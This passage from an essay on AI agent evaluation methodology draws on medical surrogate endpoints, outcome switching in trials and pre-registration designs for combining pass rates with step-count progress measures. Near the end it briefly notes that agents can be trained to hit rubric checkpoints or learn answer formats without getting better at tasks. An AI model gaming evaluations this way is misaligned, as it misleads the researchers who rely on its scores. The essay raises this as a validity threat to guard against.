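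These conditions are awkward to use because a trial must first show an effect on the final outcome, which is what researchers hoped to avoid by using a surrogate. The last condition also treats a nonsignificant result as evidence that no effect remains, so a small trial could meet it simply because it has low power. Molenberghs (2002) adds that Prentice's working criteria match the definition only for yes-or-no outcomes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

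Cancer researchers often compare whole trials instead. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes plotting each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the final outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate has so far predicted the effect on the final outcome well. The rank correlation of 0.97 between partial scores and pass rates on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is weaker evidence, because it compares the scores of different systems and doesn't show whether a change that raises a system's partial score also raises its pass rate.

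A single trial that finds an effect on the surrogate but not on the final outcome doesn't refute the surrogate either. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials in which advanced cancer was a valid surrogate for death. The average power was 76% for advanced cancer and 37% for deaths, so at least 39% of such trials would find a significant effect on advanced cancer but not on deaths. The same caution applies to Active Site's trial, where people with AI got further but did not complete the core tasks more often.

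### Composite outcomes

Many heart trials count a bad outcome when a patient has any one of several events, such as death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen an artery. Combining events gives a trial more statistical power, but the most common event can dominate the result. Suppose a trial has 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients, and 20 die in each group. Another 180 untreated patients need a procedure, compared with 130 treated patients. The trial could report a 25% reduction in "death or procedure" even though the treatment prevented no deaths.

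*Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint* reviewed 63 heart trials and found that procedures to restore blood flow were the least important component, but were the most frequent and showed the largest treatment effect. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* warns of the same problem in trials for chronic kidney disease.

In DREAM, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, the primary outcome was death or a new diagnosis of diabetes. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* attributes the improvement in this combined outcome mostly to fewer diabetes diagnoses, which were much more common than deaths. It recommends checking whether the components occur about equally often and whether the treatment affects them to a similar degree. *Understanding the Use of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials* also recommends checking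 whether patients consider the components similarly important.

Rubrics for AI agents often fail all of these checks. If 20 of 25 equally weighted items concern formatting and five concern whether the numbers are right, an agent can gain 20 points by fixing five formatting errors while every number stays wrong. Giving the central items more weight helps, as does capping the score of work that fails an essential item. Reporting each group of items separately would show readers which part of the score had changed.

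### What repetition changes for AI

Researchers in a clinical trial can give a stroke patient one treatment and observe one result, whereas an AI researcher can save an agent's state halfway through a task and restart from it many times. This makes Prentice's main condition much easier to test in AI evaluation. In the example above, the researcher could start both versions from the same saved states at the milestone and compare how often they finish. Detecting a difference between completion rates of 50% and 25% takes about 55 runs per version at 80% power.

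The researcher could also start the old version from the states the new one produced. If the old version finishes only 25% of those runs, the new version is reaching the milestone in worse condition. If it still finishes 50%, the new version is probably worse at the later steps. Doctors cannot separate the two explanations this way, because they cannot move one patient's suppressed heartbeat into another patient. The starting states must come from real attempts, though, because prepared ones can be misleading, as Højmark and colleagues found with script editing.

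Comparing whole trials is also easier in AI evaluation than in medicine. A laboratory could take 30 past changes to its agents and plot each change's effect on the step count against its effect on the pass rate. It should measure the two effects on separate runs. A completed run raises both scores, so if both effects were measured on the same runs, a few lucky completions would make the step count look like a better predictor than it is.

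One of medicine's main reasons for using surrogates is that deaths can take years and thousands of patients to count. That reason is weaker when an AI agent is cheap to run. When the ten-step agent improved at every step, detecting the improvement by pass rate took only about 75 more runs per version than detecting it by step count. Many researchers could afford those runs and avoid relying on a surrogate. That isn't an option if the agent never finishes, if each run costs hundreds of dollars, or if the study involves people, as Active Site's did. In AI evaluation, a second study like the one that overturned the NXY-059 result could take days rather than years, but rerunning the same tasks would not show whether the result holds on new ones.

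A surrogate outcome may also become unreliable sooner in AI evaluation than in medicine. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites blood pressure as a well-established marker in heart disease, and doctors can rely on it partly because human bodies change little over decades. A step count that predicted task completion for last year's agents may not do so for a model with different training, particularly if its developer trained it to earn partial credit. Researchers would need to check that the step count still predicts completion for each new kind of system. Because runs cost little, researchers can also more easily switch outcomes without saying so, as some clinical trial researchers have done.

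## Registering a progress measure: records, arguments and designs

If an agent has not improved, a researcher who tests five independent progress measures at the 5% level and reports the best one has a 22.6% chance of claiming an improvement. Real progress measures overlap, which lowers this chance but does not bring it down to 5%. With one-sided tests, it is about 17% if every pair of measures has a correlation of 0.5, and about 12% if the correlation is 0.8.

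The researcher can name one measure before the first run, or name all five and make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold among the tests, so each of the five measures has to reach 1%. Either remedy works only if researchers report the outcomes they registered, which medical researchers have often failed to do.

### Outcomes dropped and added in medical trials

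In late 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (*COMPare*, 2019). They compared the outcomes reported in each paper with those the trial's researchers had named before it began, using a public protocol or, if there was none, the trial's registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper openly declared the change.

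| Outcomes named before the trial | Total | Correctly reported | Missing from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 97 | 74 (76%) | 19 |
| Secondary | 818 | 450 (55%) | 367 |

The papers also contained 365 new outcomes that their authors did not declare as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy. (Other papers quote slightly different totals for the same project. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, for example, gives 354 outcomes dropped and 357 added.)

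These counts don't show that researchers switched outcomes to get better results. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies had checked whether switching favoured statistically significant outcomes, and it did in half of the trials.

The team wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT, the reporting guideline the team used as its standard, allows researchers to change outcomes as long as they declare and explain the change. The *Annals* editors also argued that the discrepancies didn't affect the trials' conclusions. That may often have been true, but readers can't judge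 that without knowing which outcomes are missing.

*NEJM* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of new outcomes in the papers. *NEJM* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which the team had found took one to seven hours per trial.

Some editors considered registry entries less reliable than protocols. The team agreed, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol before they started. For one trial, two registries and a protocol from the same period each listed a different set of outcomes, so its authors could have matched their paper to any of the three.

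The researchers who ran the trials raised a better objection, which Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) discuss in a companion paper. Goldacre's team had counted every time point as a separate outcome. In one trial that measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, this produced 21 undeclared outcomes. Nobody made 21 separate decisions, so the total of 365 overstates how often researchers changed their plans. But researchers could still choose which time point to emphasise, just as evaluators of an AI agent could choose between its score after 30 minutes, its peak score and its final score.

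Another group of trial researchers replied that they had finalized their outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. Active Site also changed its trial's criteria before unblinding, but it disclosed the changes in its paper.

The criticism had some effect. Lewis reports in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* that *Annals* began to require authors to submit their protocols along with any changes. On its website, COMPare calls this a clear improvement but complains that the editors made the change quietly.

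A similar audit of AI research would usually have no registered outcomes to check. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility* that AI venues do not require pre-registration, and that NeurIPS workshops on it in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published evaluation results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Their reporting framework includes pre-registration, but their platform relies on separate registries to record commitments made before a run.

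Vaccaro argues for registering even cheap experiments, because low cost makes it easier to try many versions and report only one. This is a reply to the economists Horton, Filippas and Manning, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Sharing the code lets others repeat the reported version but doesn't reveal the versions that the researcher abandoned. A dishonest researcher could still explore first and register afterwards, so Vaccaro's template has researchers describe the history of their pilot tests and state that data collection has not begun.

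### A study that required two outcomes

One registration from August 2026 goes to great lengths to rule out favourable readings. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) had two OpenAI models write a small program from each of several written accounts of psychological theories. Some accounts were in connected prose, while others put the same statements under labels for what to hold fixed, what to change and which response to expect. Panossian predicted that the two models' programs for the same theory would behave more alike with the labelled format.

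The study had two primary outcomes. The first was a graded measure of how much closer the two models' programs became. The second was whether a program was closer to its partner than to programs for other theories, which would make it possible to match the pairs. The partner had to be closer in at least 80% of these comparisons, where chance is 50%. Programs can become closer and still be impossible to match, much as an agent can complete more steps and still never finish a task. Panossian registered that this pattern would count as leaving the prediction unsupported.

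The prediction covered changes to one input and to two, on both raw and ranked data. To succeed, it had to meet all 27 criteria for each of these four combinations, and it passed 19 of the 108 checks. Correct matches won between 47% and 52% of the comparisons, which is what chance would produce.

When two inputs changed, the labelled format brought the programs closer by 0.517 on a scale from −2 to 2 (p = 0.00125), which met even the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 for the study's 20 tests. On ranked data, the improvement was only 0.069, below the registered minimum of 0.15.

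Panossian could not make this the paper's headline, because the closeness measure was only one of two outcomes that had to succeed. For the additional analyses, the registration stated that if the main prediction failed, "no secondary result may be offered as a partial or consolation finding". It also specified the sentence that Panossian would have to publish in that case, followed by every failed criterion.

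Readers can also check that the plan came before the format assignments. Panossian sealed the plan with public timestamps, then assigned the formats using random bits that a US government service generated after the sealing.

The rule was probably too strict. If the 108 checks were independent and each had a 99% chance of passing, a correct prediction would pass them all only 34% of the time. The minimum of 0.15 also suited the ranked data poorly, because ranking shrinks the differences the measure depends on. Panossian noticed this only after seeing the results and left the verdict unchanged. The study also had no positive control, a comparison with a known difference, so nobody can say how large an effect the measures could have detected.

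### A confirmed prediction that noise would also produce

A second registration from the same month had the opposite problem, an uninformative success. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied attempts to find the files that a programmer would have to change to fix a reported problem. It compared two ways of identifying the step that mattered most in an attempt. In one, a language model read the whole record and chose a step. In the other, the researchers restarted the agent several times from selected points and estimated how much the expected result changed between them.

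They predicted that the two methods would choose different steps in 40% to 75% of attempts, and registered that a figure below 20% would refute the prediction. The methods disagreed in 68 of 70 attempts, or 97.1%. They first recorded this result as "direction confirmed", although it was well above the range they had predicted.

The researchers later withdrew that interpretation because the restart estimates were mostly noise. Of 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The restart method was in effect choosing at random among about five points, while the language model chose among about 20 steps. If the language model had also chosen at random, the two would have agreed about one time in 20 and disagreed in 66 or 67 of the 70 attempts, almost exactly the number observed.

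The registered threshold did not protect against a bad reference method. The prediction could fail only if disagreement fell below 20%, and a useless reference method pushes disagreement towards 100%, so the prediction was least likely to fail when the measurement was worst. If the researchers had calculated the chance level first, they would have seen that a high figure could not support their prediction.

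He and colleagues did catch another error this way. To test whether seeing later steps changed the language model's choice, they had planned to cut off the record just before the step that the restart method picked. When they wrote down what would refute the prediction, they realised that this cut would shift the choices even if later steps had no influence. They switched to a fixed cut at 60% of the record.

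A progress measure for agents needs the same check before anyone registers it. If six of a task's 27 checkpoints already hold before the agent does anything, an agent that does nothing scores 22%. A comparison between two versions also has a chance level, which researchers can find by comparing two batches of runs of the old version. In the ten-step task where the old version passes each step with probability 0.70, the average number of steps completed will differ by up to 0.7 between two batches of 100 runs in 95% of comparisons. A registered prediction that the new version will complete "more steps" would count a gain of 0.1 as a success, even though it falls within that range.

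### The case for a progress measure as the primary outcome

The main argument for registering a progress measure is statistical power. When every step of the ten-step task improves, a study that measures the step count needs only about half as many runs as one that measures the pass rate. He et al. scored the share of target files found for a similar reason. An intervention could change this score on 98.6% of their tasks, but a pass-or-fail result on only 73.2%.

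The best argument against registering a step count is that its advantage over the pass rate is not guaranteed. If only the last step improves, the step count can need 87 times as many runs as the pass rate. A researcher who expects broad improvement therefore needs a reason, such as pilot data or the nature of the change.

A progress measure can also prevent results that tell readers almost nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much zero events in n attempts should shift the odds between two possible rates, p₁ and p₀. Kaur applies the formula to harmful outputs, but it works equally well for completed tasks:

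((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ

Suppose an agent's true completion rate is either 5% or 1%. If it fails all 20 attempts, the odds in favor of the lower rate rise by a factor of only 2.3. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 failures in a row raise those odds by a factor of only 1.3. Counting the steps completed in the same attempts could show clearly whether the agent had improved at the early steps.

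But the formula also shows when zero passes is an informative result. It takes 56 failures in a row to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate when comparing pass rates of 5% and 1%, and 458 when comparing 1% and 0.5%. A researcher who can do that many runs doesn't need a substitute measure.

A third argument is that progress measures let researchers make predictions that could be proved wrong while success is still rare. If neither version of an agent ever finishes the task, a prediction that their pass rates will not differ is bound to hold. Even then, a prediction that no run will get past step 6 could be proved wrong by the first run.

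Progress measures aren't the only way to do this. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast used rare successes without giving partial credit. How easily a graded prediction can fail still depends on its threshold, as the 20% limit of He and colleagues shows.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that extra progress may never lead to completed tasks, just as suppressing irregular heartbeats did not save lives. A researcher can answer it by claiming only that the new version gets further. The researcher then needs no evidence about completion, as long as each step is worth measuring for its own sake or the study is about those steps. To claim more, the researcher can include restarts from saved states in the registration to test whether the extra progress leads to completions.

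Another objection to weights is that choosing them differently can reverse a comparison. Suppose a report has three research items and seven formatting items. The old version completes all the research and none of the formatting, and the new one completes six formatting items and none of the research. With equal weights, the new version scores 0.6 and the old one 0.3. If the research items carry 60% of the total weight, the old version scores 0.60 and the new one 0.34.

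Fixing the weights in advance stops the researcher from choosing the set that gives the preferred winner, though it doesn't make the weights right. Even an arbitrary choice leaves the false-positive rate at 5% if it is made before the runs. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of reasonable versions with a rule for combining them. In this example, requiring both sets of weights to favour the same version would correctly lead to no claim of overall progress.

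A language-model grader's verdicts can also change if its developer updates the model or if the model is given different information. When He and colleagues gave a judge model the whole record of an attempt instead of the first 60%, its choice of the most important step moved later in 59 of 70 attempts, on average by more than half the length of the attempt. All three judge models they tested shifted in the same direction, but they tended to pick different kinds of steps.

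The best protection against drift between studies is to keep the complete logs and grade them all at the end, in one shuffled batch, with one fixed version of the grader and no labels showing which agent produced each attempt. Any drift then affects both agents equally. The grader might still score one agent's writing style higher, so people should check a sample from each agent.

Gaming is harder to prevent, because a developer who knows the checkpoints can train an agent to reach them without getting better at the task. Pass rates have this weakness too, as when agents gained most of their points by learning the required answer format, but a list of checkpoints offers more ways to earn credit without finishing. Researchers can keep the list private until the runs are over. If they publish a cryptographic fingerprint beforehand, a short code computed from the list, others can later check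 that the list wasn't changed. This works for a single study but much less well for a public benchmark that developers use for years.

Finally, readers may mistake progress for success. "The agent completed 80% of the task" suggests the task is nearly finished, even if the missing part is the one that matters. Panossian's solution of registering the permitted sentences would work here. A researcher could commit to giving the pass rate in the same sentence as any progress result, including in the title and abstract. Journalists might still leave out the pass rate, but they would have to edit the sentence.

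### Four designs for the same experiment

A study can register both a pass rate and a progress measure, but it then needs a rule for combining them. Suppose that on the ten-step task, 3 of 100 runs of the old version finish and 9 of 100 runs of the new one do. That difference is not significant (p = 0.13 under Fisher's exact test). But the average number of steps completed rises from 2.3 to 3.6, which is significant (p = 0.002).

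The table gives the approximate chance that each design would support at least one registered claim in each of the two earlier cases, where the improvement is either from 0.70 to 0.80 at every step or from 0.3 to 0.7 at the last step alone.

| Design | Every step improves | Only the last step improves |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate primary, progress secondary | 52% | 75% |
| Both required | 51% | 5% |
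| Either sufficient, each tested at 2.5% | 83% | 65% |
| Fixed order, pass rate first | 52% | 75% |
| Fixed order, progress first | 88% | 5% |

When **the pass rate is primary and progress is secondary**, only the pass rate decides the prediction, so its test can use the full 5% significance level. With the invented result, the researcher has to report that the study did not show more completions, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −0.5 to 12.5 percentage points. The researcher should also report the step count as a registered secondary result. It is a good reason to run a larger study, but it can't confirm the prediction. If either result could count as success at the 5% level, the chance of a false success would be nearly 10% for unrelated measures.

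**If both results are required**, each test can again use 5%, because when nothing has improved, a false success would need both results to occur by chance. Here the prediction fails, and the researcher may report the extra steps only as part of a failed prediction, as Panossian did with the closeness measure. This rule suits a claim that the new version gets further and also finishes more often. It is a bad choice when the improvement might be confined to the end of the task, because the step count will then almost certainly miss it, and the prediction will fail despite a real gain in completions.

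**Either measure is sufficient.** The researcher splits the 5% between the two tests, for instance 2.5% each. The step count easily meets its threshold, so the study succeeds and the researcher may claim that the new version gets further, but may not claim more completions. Holm's method, a refinement, lets the researcher test the remaining measure at the full 5% once the other has succeeded, but the p-value for completions, 0.13, misses that threshold too. This is the only one of these designs with a good chance of success in both cases, which makes it attractive when nobody knows where the improvement will be. But "the prediction succeeded" could mean two different things, so the researcher must always name the measure.

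The researcher can test the two measures in a fixed order, each at 5%, running the second test only if the first succeeds. This keeps the chance of any false claim at 5% without splitting that 5% between the tests. In the invented result, the difference in pass rates is not significant, so if the pass rate comes first, testing stops there. The researcher can then report the difference in steps only as exploratory, even though its p-value is 0.002. If progress comes first, the study supports the claim that the new version gets further, and the researcher goes on to test the pass rate and finds no significant difference.

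Testing the pass rate first gives it the same power as making it the only primary outcome, and also allows a firm claim about progress when completions rise. Testing progress first gives the highest chance of success when every step improves, but nearly the lowest when only the last step does. A researcher who chose the order after seeing the data could always put the significant result first, and the order would then serve no purpose.

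### What the registration should fix

For the ten-step task, a registration might contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Steps | The ten steps in order, each with the file or log entry that proves it. A run that crashes keeps the steps it has completed. |
| Weights | One point per step. A run that finishes by another route gets all ten. |
| Grader | A named version of a script for eight steps and a named version of a language model, with its full instructions, for the other two. The model grades every run twice in one shuffled batch, and a person decides where the two verdicts differ. |
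| Chance level | An agent that does nothing scores 0. Two batches of 100 runs of the old version differ by less than 0.7 steps in 95% of comparisons. |
| Smallest change that matters | One step per run, on average. |
| Order of tests | Pass rate first, then step count, each at 5%. |

The entry for the smallest change is still too vague because it doesn't specify whether the estimate or the whole interval must exceed the limit. In the invented result, the new version gains 1.3 steps, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.1, so the estimate exceeds the one-step limit but the interval includes smaller gains. If the researcher plans to analyse the scores on two scales, each needs its own limit, because the same number can be easy to reach on one scale and nearly impossible on the other.

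A registration also needs a rule for failed runs. In Panossian's study, a routine check of stored files timed out in three cases, and Panossian repeated the affected runs. Read literally, the registration made the study valid only if each run was attempted once, but Panossian kept the results, reasoning that the timeouts had not affected the data. The exception mattered little because the prediction failed anyway. If the prediction had succeeded, readers would have had to decide whether to accept an exception made after the fact. Panossian recommends that future registrations specify a limited number of retries for such failures.

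The researcher may not know whether completions will be common enough to measure. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans, such as making a task easier if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. A registration for the ten-step task could state that the researcher will first run the old version 50 times and, if fewer than three runs complete the task, will test progress first and the pass rate second. Because this decision uses only the old version's results, the researcher can't base it on how the new version performs.

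The last entry states what the paper will say if the two measures disagree. If the pass rate is the primary measure, the registered sentence could be: "We did not find that the new version completes more tasks; it completed more steps, which we report as an exploratory result." If progress is primary, it could be: "The new version completes more steps, but we did not find that it finishes more tasks." The registration also needs a sentence for the reverse case, in which completions rise and the step count doesn't. This is the expected result if only the last step has improved, so the researcher should not have to explain it away as an anomaly.
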